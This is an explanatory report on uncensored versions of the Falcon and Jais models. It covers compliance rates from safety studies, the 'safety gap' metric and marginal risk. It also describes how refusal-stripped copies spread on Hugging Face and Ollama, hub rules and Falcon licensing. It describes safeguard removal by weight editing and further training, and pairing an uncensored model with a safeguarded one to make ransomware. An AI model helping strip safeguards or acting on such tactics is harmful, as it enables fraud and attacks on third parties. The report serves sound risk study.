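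The larger surveys don't settle which derivatives were published. 10a Labs found that only 1% of uncensored models came from countries outside the West and China, and gave the UAE and South Korea as examples. That 1% could include the known uncensored Falcon models and perhaps one or two Jais models. 10a Labs used English, Chinese and Japanese search terms but mentions no Arabic ones, and Sokhansanj used an English list. Both surveys could have missed a model whose maker described it only in Arabic.

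TII announced Falcon Arabic alongside Falcon-H1 in May 2025. Middle East AI News' *Falcon 3 LLM series gets first Arabic model* reported that Falcon Arabic wasn't available for download, so at first nobody outside TII could alter its weights to make an uncensored version.

Falcon-H1's case is harder to explain, because its weights were available from the start. Its hybrid design may be the reason, though this is a guess. People might have to adapt tools made for ordinary transformers before using them on it. Falcon 3 is a conventional transformer, and Hugging Face labels the 3B derivative as a Llama-type model, which suggests that software written for Meta's popular Llama models can handle it.

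### Why there may be no uncensored Jais

Nobody seems to have explained the lack of an uncensored Jais, so the possible reasons are conjecture. Some fit the evidence better than others.

Ordinary users can modify a Jais model and publish the result. Jammal, a Hugging Face user, has published several further-trained versions of the 7B Jais-adapted chat model, though nothing in their names indicates a connection to refusals.

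Custom code is a slightly better explanation, but only for the older models. Inception's Jais-13b-chat needs its own model code, which could deter people who rely on standard tools. Yet Hartford released his 40B Falcon, which also has a custom-code tag on Hugging Face. This obstacle doesn't apply to the Jais-adapted models, which use Meta's Llama 2 design, or to Jais 2, since Inception's sample code for the 8B model runs without custom code.

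Download counts don't strongly support the idea that Jais has too few users to attract many uncensored versions. In March 2026, inceptionai's *Jais-2-Family* page showed about 4,320 downloads in a month for Jais 2 8B and 5,180 for the 70B model, roughly the same as for the 3B Falcon-H1 instruct model. But downloads can overstate the number of users. Sokhansanj notes that someone who runs a model on a new cloud machine may have to download it again each time, and each download is counted as further use. The page also showed only 11 and 19 likes for the two Jais 2 models, compared with 94 for Hartford's 40B Falcon. That would make sense if most of the downloads came from researchers and companies, and few from the hobbyists who tend to make uncensored models.

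The most convincing explanation is that these hobbyists have better-known models to work on. In the survey by 10a Labs, Llama accounts for 52% of the uncensored models with an identifiable Western origin, and Alibaba's Qwen for 80% of those with a Chinese one. 10a Labs concludes that people seem to choose Qwen mainly because it is widely used. Someone who just wants a chatbot that doesn't refuse has thousands to choose from and no particular reason to make one out of Jais. This would also explain why there are so few uncensored Falcons.

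Anyone who wants an uncensored chatbot that is good at Arabic has a reason to choose Jais. They might have to prepare test questions in Arabic, but ChiKoi7 did the same for French, Spanish and Portuguese, so the language is more an inconvenience than a barrier. Jais also works in English. If language does discourage people from uncensoring Jais, it is probably because fewer of the people who make uncensored models speak Arabic or have an audience that does.

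The safety prompt could also reduce demand for uncensored versions, since users of Jais-13b-chat can remove much of what might annoy them by deleting the prompt. But this can't be the full explanation, because Jais 2 8B refused most of the harmful prompts in SalamahBench, presumably without its safety prompt.

Access conditions probably matter least. To download *Jais-30b-chat-v1*, users must log in and agree to share their contact details, which might deter people who prefer to stay anonymous. But one person who accepts these conditions could upload an altered copy that others can download without them.

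None of these reasons would stop a determined person from making an uncensored Jais. Inception has offered a Jais base model since August 2023, so anyone with enough computing power could have done with Jais what Hartford did with Falcon, without having to remove any refusals. The same method wouldn't work for Jais 2, because its makers released only chat models. Jais 3 is based on K2 Horizon. An uncensored version of K2 Horizon might not mention Jais, and none of the searches looked for one.

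## What changes when a model no longer refuses

An uncensored model attempts requests that the original would have declined, but its knowledge is roughly the same. Willingness (how often a model tries to do what a user asks) is therefore different from ability (how good the result is). Asked how to make a drug, a weak uncensored model may confidently give instructions that don't work, while a strong one may give a method that does. A test that only counts refusals would give both models the same score.

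### How often uncensored models comply

The main figures on willingness come from *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, and they are easy to misread. Sokhansanj found 8,608 repositories (model pages with their files) on Hugging Face that appeared to hold uncensored models, but tested only 20 of them, plus five unmodified models for comparison. In the September 2025 preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, the uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests on average and the unmodified ones with 18.8%. The version that a journal published a month later gives 80.0% and 19.2%. (The journal followed this in January 2026 with a two-page notice on *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, which anyone who needs the exact figures should check.)

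For the published version, GPT-5 classified the replies, counting vague or partial help as compliance. Sokhansanj also labeled 300 of the replies by hand, and all but one of those labels matched GPT-5's on whether the model had complied.

The choice of requests is a bigger problem. The paper describes 50 but prints 49, of which 23 concern Chinese rules, 14 concern EU rules and 12 are general. Some of the Chinese ones are unsafe only in China, such as a poem praising Taiwan's sovereignty or a post questioning the Communist Party's role in the Cultural Revolution. People in most other countries would expect a good chatbot to write both. The averages therefore mix requests for political speech with requests for help with crime. Compliance with plainly harmful instructions, such as a request for a phishing script aimed at elderly people, rose from almost zero to more than 75%, but that category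 contains only three requests.

The comparison group also has only five unmodified models, and one of them, a DeepSeek model, complied with about 40% of the requests, roughly twice as many as any other. Comparing each uncensored model with its own original is more informative, and the preprint's results allow this in a few cases.

| Model | Original complied | Uncensored version complied |
|---|---|---|
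| Qwen2.5 14B | 4% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 41% | 59% |

Huihui-ai made both the two uncensored Qwen models and most of the known Falcon 3 derivatives. A similar change in Falcon 3 is therefore plausible, but Sokhansanj's selection favored large, recent models and included none below 14 billion parameters, while the largest Falcon 3 has 10 billion.

In the preprint, Sokhansanj tested one Falcon model, a compressed copy of Hartford's 40B model, and no Jais models. The Falcon model complied at least partly with 82% of the requests and fully with 76%. There is no "before" figure for comparison because Hartford started from a base model and Sokhansanj tested no other Falcon.

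Hartford's Falcon complied as often as the uncensored Qwen2.5 32B, a newer and far more capable model. Across all the models tested, size had no clear relation to how often a model complied. This makes sense if the test measures only willingness, and it didn't check whether the phishing scripts would have fooled anyone.

### What happens to ability

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at the safety research organization FAR.AI measured models' willingness and ability separately. They removed the safeguards from chat models in Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families, then compared the modified models with the originals.

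To measure ability, they used nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless in themselves but draw on knowledge that would help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. The researchers took whichever of the four answers the model rated most likely, so a refusal couldn't hide what it knew. To measure willingness, they used 1,111 openly dangerous questions and counted how often the model helped. They then multiplied the two:

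effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The safety gap is the difference between this score with the safeguards removed and the score with them in place.

In the Llama family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter model to about 85% for the 405-billion-parameter one. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy, but it raised the share of dangerous questions the models helped with from typically under 5% to as much as 95%.

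Suppose compliance rises from 5% to 95% at both sizes. The small model's score then goes from 0.03 to 0.52, and the large model's from 0.04 to 0.81. The two originals look almost equally safe, but removing refusals raises the score by about 0.50 for the small model and 0.77 for the large one. A developer who tests only the originals would miss this difference. The formula also inflates weak models' scores, because a model that knew nothing and guessed would still get a quarter of the answers right.

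The gap widened with model size in both families, though Dombrowski and colleagues say they would need to test more families to call this a general pattern. They also call their score a proxy. Picking the right answer from four options is easier than giving someone usable instructions, so the score may overstate the danger.

Removing refusals sometimes makes a model worse at ordinary tasks. In tests, removing them by further training typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with larger models losing less. Editing the weights to suppress refusals hardly changed quality. The known Falcon 3 derivatives were made by editing weights, so they have probably kept most of their ability.

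### Added risk

An uncensored derivative that answers harmful requests, and is capable enough to help with them, still may not add much harm if people can easily get the same help elsewhere. Its added risk is the harm it makes possible beyond what other models and sources such as books and search engines already allow.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls this "marginal risk". More than 100 experts contributed to the report. The UAE was represented on its advisory panel, and G42, Inception's parent company, was one of its industry reviewers.

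Bengio and colleagues say that open-weight models help people with fewer resources do research and build products, including for languages that larger developers neglect. They weigh these benefits against the maker's loss of control over safeguards, monitoring and recall, and don't conclude that open-weight models are too dangerous to release. They think the benefits may outweigh the extra risk when a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers are willing to accept.

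They also point out a weakness in judging releases by added risk. Each new model may be only slightly more dangerous than those already available, so each release looks acceptable while the total risk keeps growing. A developer can reasonably defend one release by saying that others have already released something similar, but could use the same defense for every release in a long series.

It also matters whether we are judging the developer's decision to publish a model or someone else's decision to upload an uncensored copy. Sokhansanj cites a team that stripped most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200. If removal is that cheap, a developer that publishes an ordinary chat model has in effect published the uncensored version too. The person who later uploads an uncensored copy mainly adds convenience for people who lack the skill or patience to make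 their own, though that is still of some use to a careless or impulsive wrongdoer.

Evidence of harm is thin, partly because the models run on private computers. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that several users of X said they had used altered models to make pornography, and that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building. These anecdotes suggest that people with bad intentions try such models, but don't show that the models gave them anything they couldn't have found elsewhere.

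The evidence is stronger for images. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This shows that people can do serious harm with altered open models, but Falcon and Jais mostly produce text, so the same pattern may not hold for them.

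### What this means for Falcon and Jais

Hartford's 2023 Falcons now add almost nothing for someone seeking dangerous technical help. They comply readily, but many other uncensored models contain more knowledge. Much the same is true of the Falcon 3 derivatives, which are all smaller than the uncensored Qwen models in Sokhansanj's test.

A less capable model can still be useful in combination with a stronger one. Sokhansanj cites researchers who produced ransomware by using an uncensored model to write a basic version and a more capable, safeguarded model to improve it. This weakens the argument that a mediocre model is harmless. Falcon isn't special in this respect, though, since another uncensored model could be used the same way.

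How much a newer model would change depends on how often it already refuses. In SalamahBench, Falcon-H1R refused about 95% of harmful prompts and Jais 2 8B about 65%, so removing refusals would change Falcon-H1R's behavior more. The ordinary Jais 2 already gives some of the help that an uncensored version would.

Jais models can also lose refusals unintentionally. Dombrowski and colleagues cite earlier research in which further training on harmless examples made models less safe. Jammal's versions of Jais may refuse less than the original for this reason. A search for "uncensored" would not find such models.

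The largest Jais 3 model is the most likely to matter for technical harm. If the pattern in Llama and Qwen holds, a model with 375 billion parameters should have a much wider safety gap than one with 8 billion. But since K2 Horizon is already public, an uncensored Jais 3 would add only what the Jais team's training contributed, which is presumably mostly Arabic. It would also need about 190 gigabytes of memory even at four bits per parameter, so few people could run it at home.

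### Whether strong Arabic makes a weaker model matter more

Dombrowski and colleagues studied weapons and cyberattacks, where a wrong answer is usually useless. Accuracy matters less in fraud and propaganda. A scam message doesn't need expert knowledge, but it has to sound like the bank or relative the scammer is impersonating. A small model that writes natural Arabic might be more useful for this than a much larger one that writes stiffly or makes mistakes a native speaker would notice.

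This is the most plausible way an uncensored Jais or Falcon could add risk. The added risk would be greatest in dialects, which other developers have had less reason to work on. Scammers would also find the cultural fit that Preslav Nakov values in Jais just as useful.

The general evidence supports part of the argument. Bengio and colleagues report that the use of AI in scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, though there is little systematic data on how common or serious it is. They also report that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experiments on influence. Neither finding is about Arabic or uncensored models. Sokhansanj's phishing request shows that refusals hinder openly fraudulent requests, but it was in English.

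The added risk may not be large, because criminals can already get Arabic from other uncensored models. An uncensored version of Llama-3.3 70B, for example, was among the 20 models that Sokhansanj tested. Falcon-H1 Arabic beat Llama-3.3 70B in TII's own evaluation, so an uncensored Falcon-H1 Arabic might offer somewhat better Arabic on cheaper hardware, rather than something entirely new.

A swindler may not need an uncensored model, because a request for a polite message asking customers to confirm their account details looks like ordinary office work. So does a request for a stirring article about a border dispute. A chat model with its refusals intact could reasonably help with either. Removing refusals matters more when the user can't disguise the purpose, or wants to produce thousands of messages without checking which ones the model declined to write.

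Researchers could test this fairly easily by asking native speakers from several Arab countries to rate scam messages from an altered Jais, an altered Qwen and an ordinary chatbot, without telling them which model wrote which message. If the altered Jais's messages rated no better than the others, its Arabic would add little risk. Until someone does this, the concern is reasonable but unproven.

### The case for uncensored models

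People have good reasons to want a model that refuses less, though not all of these are reasons to publish one that never refuses.

Safety researchers need uncensored models to find out what a model could do if misused. Dombrowski and colleagues show that testing a model with its safeguards in place reveals little about this. But they altered the models themselves for their tests, and they released their dangerous questions without answers. Their work is therefore a good argument for making uncensored models in a laboratory, and a weaker one for uploading them. Published copies make it easier for others to check a result, but most research groups can make their own when removing the safeguards costs little.

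Hartford gives the example of a novelist who needs a character to commit murder. A murder scene hurts nobody, and a model that won't write one is a poor tool for fiction. The usual reply is that a developer can train a model to write violent scenes but refuse instructions that would work in real life, which fiction rarely needs. That is a better design, but it doesn't help a novelist whose model wasn't trained that way. An uncensored model may be a sensible choice for that novelist, but the same file is available to everyone else.

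Security work is harder to separate from misuse. People who test a company's defenses have to write code that attacks them, so a model that refuses to write it is of little use. 10a Labs found applications that use uncensored models and classified 16% of them as cybersecurity tools. It also judged that three-quarters of all the applications could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes, which suggests that it is hard to learn much about an application's users from its design. A company could instead offer a less restricted model on its own servers to testers whose identity it has checked. But testers would then have to send that company details of their clients' security weaknesses, and keeping such information private is one of the best reasons to run a model locally.

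Ordinary users are more likely to encounter over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Ai2, an American research institute, gives the example of a model that refuses to explain how to break into the car detailing business because it misreads the question as one about breaking into cars. Developers can reduce this fault in the training by using pairs of similar-looking requests that deserve different answers, and Ai2 built a set of examples for this purpose. Fixing such mistakes makes more sense than removing every refusal, including the correct ones. Users of Falcon and Jais can't easily tell how often these models over-refuse, because SalamahBench doesn't measure it.

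The objection to political limits is the strongest of these arguments, especially in the Gulf. Jais 2's training and safety prompt include political caution as part of safety, and users may reasonably not want a developer or government to decide which opinions their own computer can help them write. Sokhansanj's Chinese requests unintentionally support this objection, because the test counts an uncensored model's poem about Taiwan as unsafe when many people would consider it an improvement.

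Removing refusals does not reliably correct political bias, in Jais 2 or any other model. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* found that AI models often refused to say whether people should support or protest against a government. When they did answer, they were more likely to advise against protest if the government restricted speech. An uncensored version of such a model would answer more often but could well give the same advice.

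Sokhansanj suggests letting communities or individual users adjust a model's values, so they don't have to choose between a model with somebody else's politics and one with no safeguards. For Jais, that could mean making the political guidelines optional while keeping the refusals about weapons and fraud. A determined person could still remove those refusals, but people who only want to discuss politics would have less reason to look for an uncensored copy.

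## How copies spread and outlast removal

At full precision, huihui-ai's uncensored version of Falcon 3 10B takes up about 21 gigabytes, too much for most laptops, but other accounts soon published compressed copies. These copies also make the model hard to remove, because each one works without the original.

### The spread of one Falcon derivative

By April 2025, huihui-ai's page for the 10B model listed 18 compressed versions, three merges (blends with other models), two adapters (small sets of add-on weights) and one further-trained version. The page showed only 71 downloads in the previous month, so heavy demand can't explain all this copying.

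Triangle104's *Falcon3-10B-Instruct-abliterated-Q6_K-GGUF* contains a single compressed file of 8.46 gigabytes. Melvin56 compressed the same model more heavily, and that copy had 25 downloads in January 2025. For the smaller 1B model, bartowski put on one page 21 compressed files ranging from 727 megabytes to 1.78 gigabytes, so users could pick the best one their computer could handle.

darkc0de trained huihui-ai's 10B version further to remove its remaining refusals and published the result in compressed form. This model was two steps from TII's original, and darkc0de labeled it Apache 2.0, whereas Triangle104 had kept TII's licence label on its copy.

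Huihui-ai itself also published the models on a second hub, Ollama, where its listing offers 21 versions across the four sizes. The standard 10B download is 6.3 gigabytes. Every page in the listing shows one download total for the whole family. That total was 1,618 in April 2026 (*falcon3-abliterated:1b-instruct-q8_0*), 1,711 in May (the main listing), and 1,816 in June (*falcon3-abliterated:1b*). The family was gaining roughly 100 downloads a month, although nobody had updated the models in over a year.

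The altered Falcon 3 still has a very small audience. huihui_ai's altered versions of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, have about 672,800 downloads on Ollama, some 370 times as many. The publisher compressed and uploaded Falcon 3 alongside far more popular models because adding one more takes almost no effort.

It is unknown whether any application uses one of these copies. 10a Labs names none built on Falcon, and nobody searched separately for one.

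Hartford's 2023 Falcon spread in much the same way. TheBloke's *WizardLM-Uncensored-Falcon-40B-GGML* offered the 40B model in ten compressed sizes, the smallest 13.7 gigabytes, compared with about 80 for the uncompressed weights. These files were still online in May 2025, almost two years later. maddes8cht's *ehartford-WizardLM-Uncensored-Falcon-40b-gguf* contains the same model in GGUF, the file format that the Falcon 3 copies also use. Software for running models changes quickly and can make an old file useless even if nobody deletes it, but a new copy in a current format keeps the model usable.

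### How common this is

The best evidence on the wider pattern is the survey by 10a Labs, covering January 2024 to early March 2026. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for words associated with uncensored models, collected everything 15 prolific publishers had uploaded, and had GPT-5 sort the results. It then searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for applications that use such models.

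| What 10a Labs counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate repositories on Hugging Face | 17,727 |
| Repositories connected with removing safeguards | 12,360 |
| – original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| – compressed copies | 8,164 |
| – merges | 547 |
| – malicious datasets | 178 |
| Applications on GitHub | 1,643 |
| – explicitly malicious | 411 (25%) |

There were about 2.4 compressed copies for each original on average, but the number varied widely. Other accounts made roughly 1,800 copies of huihui-ai's 192 models, an average of more than nine each. Without huihui-ai, the overall average falls to about 1.9. Falcon 3 10B had 18 copies, about twice the huihui-ai average.

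These are counts of repositories, so they overstate how many independent backups exist. Bartowski put 21 files in one repository, whereas Triangle104's repository holds a single file and has the compression level in its name. An account that makes a separate repository for each compression level can add several to the count for one model, and all of them disappear if the account is removed.

Making uncensored models and copying them are mostly separate activities. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that made them, 61% of which published only one, and at least 1,011 that redistributed them. Only 24% of the makers also redistributed. Copying is much more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the compressed copies:

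- mradermacher, 36%
- Triangle104, 11%
- RichardErkhov, 4%

Even this understates the concentration, since RichardErkhov claims membership of "Team mradermacher". The three seem to have had different aims. Triangle104 picked models with words such as "uncensored" in their descriptions, and these models made up 74% of its output. RichardErkhov has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, of which only 6% are uncensored. Mradermacher takes public requests, so anyone can ask for a compressed copy of an obscure model.

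10a Labs calls redistribution the narrowest point in the system and argues that changes at a few accounts would affect more of the supply than action against the makers. The arithmetic supports this, but the big redistributors have no skill or material that others lack. If mradermacher stopped, somebody else could compress the same models, and probably would compress the popular ones.

The number of originals has also grown quickly. Makers published about 89 a month until a tool released in late 2025 automated most of the work, and about 338 a month afterwards. WNYC similarly reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 refusal-stripped models in 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

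### The applications

The 411 applications that 10a Labs classified as explicitly malicious are for purposes such as hacking, fraud and writing malware, but few people seem to use most of the applications in the survey. All 1,643 together have about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes), an average of about seven each, and the total includes projects that only recommend an uncensored model.

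About 30 new applications appeared each month in mid-2024, and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began before the surge in uncensored models, while Ollama was becoming easier to use. Ollama appears in the instructions for 43% of the applications, and direct downloads from Hugging Face appear in those for 14%. 10a Labs infers that developers respond to how easy a model is to install rather than to how many models exist. This inference is uncertain because AI tools were also making all kinds of software easier to write in 2025, and 10a Labs doesn't compare these applications with GitHub projects in general.

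The two main publishers of uncensored Falcon models also supply models for these applications, though not Falcons. Hartford's Dolphin family powers 499 of the applications, or 30%, largely because Ollama offers it by default. Huihui-ai's models power 109, and these applications have more stars than those built on any other identified group of models.

### How far to trust the counts

GPT-5 classified each repository once, and 10a Labs neither had people check the classifications nor measured the error rate. The "explicitly malicious" figure is the least reliable because it depends on judging what a developer intended.

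The survey also leaves out private repositories, self-hosted models, and the Chinese sites ModelScope and Gitee. GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per search, which cut off some of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean searches. These gaps can only make the totals too low, but misclassified repositories could skew them in either direction. The general scale is believable, since Sokhansanj's separate search in 2025 found 8,608 repositories, but both surveys relied heavily on the names publishers gave their models.

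### The UAE's share

10a Labs traces 57% of the modified models to Western developers, 38% to Chinese ones and 1% to developers elsewhere, such as the UAE and South Korea. It couldn't identify the origin of the rest.

One percent of 12,360 repositories is about 124, but 10a Labs rounds to whole percentages, so the true number could be as high as 185. That is the most it could have identified as coming from UAE models, and the real number must be lower because the 1% also includes South Korean models. 10a Labs doesn't make clear which total the percentage refers to, and it gives the share of unknown origin as 4% in one place and 6.3% in another. If the 1% covers only original models, the maximum is about 52.

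The known Falcon 3 models could account for a good part of this. If huihui-ai's four were copied at the average rate for its models, there would be about 40 repositories, including the originals. Under the larger upper limit, there could also be some uncensored Jais models, but not hundreds.

However, 10a Labs may have put some UAE derivatives in the wrong category. It could easily have counted an uncensored Jais-adapted model as Western because of its Llama 2 ancestry, or a Falcon 3 derivative because of its Llama-type label. Another 777 repositories have no identified origin. The ceiling therefore covers only the models 10a Labs recognized as Emirati, and the actual number could be higher.

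The survey also starts too late to include Hartford's Falcons and TheBloke's compressed copies, which all date from 2023, so a full count of uncensored Falcons would have to add them.

### What the hubs forbid

Hugging Face hosts thousands of uncensored models, so it apparently doesn't consider a lack of refusals reason enough to remove one. Its rules are mostly about purpose. They ban content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* by ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms. A general chatbot that happens to answer questions about malware doesn't clearly fall under either ban.

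ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* describes a broader rule that requires users, before uploading anything, to take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that people could use it to produce child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Read literally, this could cover almost any model whose maker deliberately removed its refusals. But ConductAtlas says the provision is for Australian users, so it may not apply to everyone.

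Short of deleting a flagged model, Hugging Face can make it less visible, ask its author to make it private, put it behind an access gate, or disable it. Hugging Face introduced its community policy in June 2023, less than two weeks after Hartford's 40B Falcon appeared. *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) says the company will help users and authors settle conflicts together, "intervening only when necessary".

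Hugging Face has since removed at least one uncensored model. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026), Stokel-Walker reports that in early October the company took down a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyberattacks. It left up another uncensored GLM-5.3 from the same creator, as well as other accounts' models that were also advertised for attacks. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed only the one.

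On this evidence, Hugging Face is fairly unlikely to remove the Falcon derivatives. Huihui-ai says on its pages that the models lack refusals but doesn't promote them for hacking, and Hugging Face has left up other models that are promoted for hacking.

Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. It may change the site's rules, though it has given no sign of wanting fewer models. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promises continued support for open-weight models "from every model builder" and says the site has more than 3 million models. The 12,360 repositories in the 10a Labs survey would be about 0.4% of that, a share small enough to overlook, though judging each one individually would take a good deal of work.

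Ollama's *Terms of Service* (2026) are shorter and vaguer. They require users to act lawfully and not to transmit "harmful, offensive, or illegal content", and they don't mention uncensored models. Ollama could presumably call such a model harmful, but huihui_ai's listing, which describes its Falcon models as uncensored, was still up in June.

GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* bans projects that encourage people to use AI to make child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. An application doesn't break this rule just by using an uncensored model.

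### Access gates and takedown notices

An access gate, like the one on Jais-30b-chat-v1, gives a model's author a record of who has requested the files. Hugging Face's *Gated models* explains that users must share their username and email address, and that the author can ask for other information.

Whoever publishes an uncensored version of a gated model decides whether to gate it and receives any contact details users submit. The GLM-5.3 model that Hugging Face left up has such a gate, but the gate doesn't make the model refuse more requests from people who sign up.

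A developer can send either hub a copyright notice to have someone else's copy taken down. Ollama promises to remove infringing material and, where appropriate, ban repeat offenders. At Hugging Face, the uploader can contest the notice. If the reply meets the legal requirements, the complainant has 14 US business days to take legal action. TII would therefore need a claim that its licence supports, and might have to be ready to sue over a model with a few dozen downloads a month.

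Anyone can also report a model on ethical or legal grounds with a button on its page. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, this opens a public discussion.

### What removal achieves

Triangle104, a large redistributor, had published 936 compressed copies of uncensored models on Hugging Face, including one of Falcon 3 10B. Its account and models disappeared from the site sometime between March and September 2026. 10a Labs doesn't say whether Hugging Face or the owner removed them.

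10a Labs says that these models persist as copies elsewhere, but it doesn't report checking how many of the 936 are still available. The claim holds for Falcon 3 10B, because huihui_ai's own copies on Ollama don't depend on Triangle104's account. For some obscure models, Triangle104 may have made the only compressed copy. Although the average is 2.4 copies per model, many models could have none, and deleting one of those could remove it for good.

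When a user closes an account, Hugging Face tries to delete that user's repositories within 90 days but leaves other users' copies in place, according to its *Terms of Service* (2022). Publishing a repository also gives every other user a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence to copy and adapt it through the site. A maker who regrets uploading an uncensored model can take down their own repository but can't make other users delete their copies.

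Sometimes a removal prompts more copying. In 2025 the image-model site Civitai announced a ban on models that imitate real people and gave uploaders a short time to prepare. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users organized to save the models and upload them to Hugging Face. Those users cared strongly about the models, and the advance notice helped them. No one is known to care that much about Falcon 3, so a quiet removal from both hubs might meet much less resistance.

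Even then, someone could make the derivative again from TII's original, much as ChiKoi7 did with Falcon 3 3B. If TII also deleted its own pages, other people's copies would still be available, such as ChipHolmes' *Falcon3-10B-Base-archive*, a duplicate of one of TII's base models.

Removal can still help by making these models harder to find. Alan Woodward, a security expert whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, accepts that determined criminals could strip out safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering the uncensored models to everyone. If application developers mostly use whatever is easiest to install, as 10a Labs believes, taking a model off Ollama would probably reduce casual use more than deleting its original page on Hugging Face.

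### Whether TII or Inception has asked for removals

It isn't known whether TII or Inception has ever asked a hub to remove a derivative. Nobody searched specifically for such requests, so the lack of any in the record is only weak evidence that none were made.

Huihui-ai's 3B model was still on Hugging Face in March 2026, more than a year after its release, and all four sizes were on Ollama in June. If TII objected to the models, it hadn't got them removed by those dates. In March, the 3B model's discussion page on Hugging Face had no open or closed discussions. Reporting a model opens a public discussion, so it seems that neither TII nor anyone else had used the report button on that page, unless Hugging Face had deleted the discussion. A copyright notice wouldn't have appeared there because it is sent by email.

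## What the licences allowed and forbade

None of TII's licences for Falcon's weights forbids removing a model's refusals. The later ones restrict what people may do with the model, altered or not, and require anyone who publishes an altered copy to pass those restrictions on. Jais has an Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't restrict how the model is used. In 2024 Inception published terms of use for Jais that ban bypassing its "safety mitigations", but those terms probably don't apply to downloaded weights.

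| Licence | Modification | Limits on use | Limits carry over to derivatives | Notices required | Termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Falcon licence, May 2023 (7B and 40B) | Allowed | Commercial use needs permission | Yes | Yes | Patent rights only |
| Apache 2.0 (Falcon 7B and 40B, Jais) | Allowed | None | No | Yes | Patent rights only |
| Falcon 180B licence, September 2023 | Allowed | Acceptable use policy and a limit on shared hosting | Yes | Yes | Patent rights only |
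| Falcon 2, Falcon Mamba and Falcon 3 licences, 2024 | Allowed | Acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes | Patent rights only |

Under all of these licences, a user who sues somebody for patent infringement over the model loses the patent rights that came with it. None of the licences has a clause that ends the copyright permission when a user breaks the rules.

### From royalties to Apache 2.0

The first Falcon licence mostly dealt with payment for commercial use. Reuters' *Abu Dhabi makes its Falcon 40B AI model open source* (2023) reported Falcon 40B's release on May 25, 2023. TII's licence (2023) for the 7B and 40B models let anyone alter and share them, but commercial users had to apply for permission. The default royalty was 10 percent of yearly revenue above $1 million, so a company that earned $3 million from Falcon in a year would have owed $200,000.

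That licence had no acceptable use policy, but it required anyone without commercial permission to publish an altered Falcon under the same licence and make its "source" available. TII defined "source" to include training data, so someone who trained an uncensored Falcon would have had to share the training examples too.

These rules applied to Falcon 40B for six days. *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023), a TII press release dated May 31, announced the switch to Apache 2.0. It doesn't mention Falcon 7B, but *Falcon Models*, a list on TII's website, gives that model the same licence.

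Apache 2.0 lets people alter a model, publish the result and sell it. They have to include the licence, mark the files they changed and keep copyright notices, but they can use the model for anything and offer their own changes under different terms. Hartford's uncensored 40B model was online by June 3, three days after the switch to Apache 2.0, so he didn't need TII's approval and was right to label it Apache 2.0.

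TII has since made the terms for Falcon 40B slightly less clear. Its list of models also describes the download as "subject to our Terms & Conditions and Acceptable Use Policy". The same sentence appears under several later models, so TII may have copied it. TII's licences for those later models each define the models they cover, and none includes Falcon 40B. In any case, Apache 2.0 permission is irrevocable, so people who received the model on those terms can keep using it and passing it on.

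### New limits from Falcon 180B onwards

With Falcon 180B, TII went back to writing its own licences (TII 2024). The September 2023 licence added an acceptable use policy and required anyone offering outside developers shared API access to the model, or to a further-trained version of it, to get a separate licence from TII. According to TII's *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies can still run the model on their own or rented machines and sell applications that use it.

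For an uncensored version, this would have had an odd effect. Its maker could have offered the file for download or built a chatbot on it, but would have needed TII's permission to sell API access. Like the royalty rule in the first licence, this limit seems to be there for commercial reasons. (The licence also tells people to pass on the hosting limits "set out in Section 8", which is actually the section on trademarks. Hosting is in Section 9.)

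In *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* (Open Future, 2023), Alek Tarkowski argues that either of the two additions means the licence is no longer open source, but that they need separate treatment. He sees limits on harmful uses as a way to balance sharing with managing risk, and is more critical of the hosting clause, which he calls anti-competitive. He suspects that the clause protected TII's relationship with Amazon, because TII trained Falcon 180B on Amazon's cloud and Amazon offered the model to its customers.

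TII dropped the hosting limit from its licences for Falcon 2 (May 2024), Falcon Mamba (August) and Falcon 3 (December), and otherwise changed very little. The December licence covers any model TII attaches it to, not just Falcon 3. Some model pages call these licences version 2.0, while the texts on TII's site are version 1.0 or have no version number, but the terms are presumably the same.

TII apparently still uses the December text. The page for TII's *Falcon-H1-7B-Base* gives its licence as the "Falcon-LLM License", a name that also appears on the Falcon 3 derivatives. Aletihad's *Technology Innovation Institute announces release of Falcon H1R 7B AI model* (2026) calls the newer model's licence the Falcon TII License, which is close to the December text's own name. But TII hasn't given up Apache 2.0 completely. *Falcon-Perception-300M*, a listing by the software vendor Mixpeek, gives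 that licence for one of TII's recent vision models.

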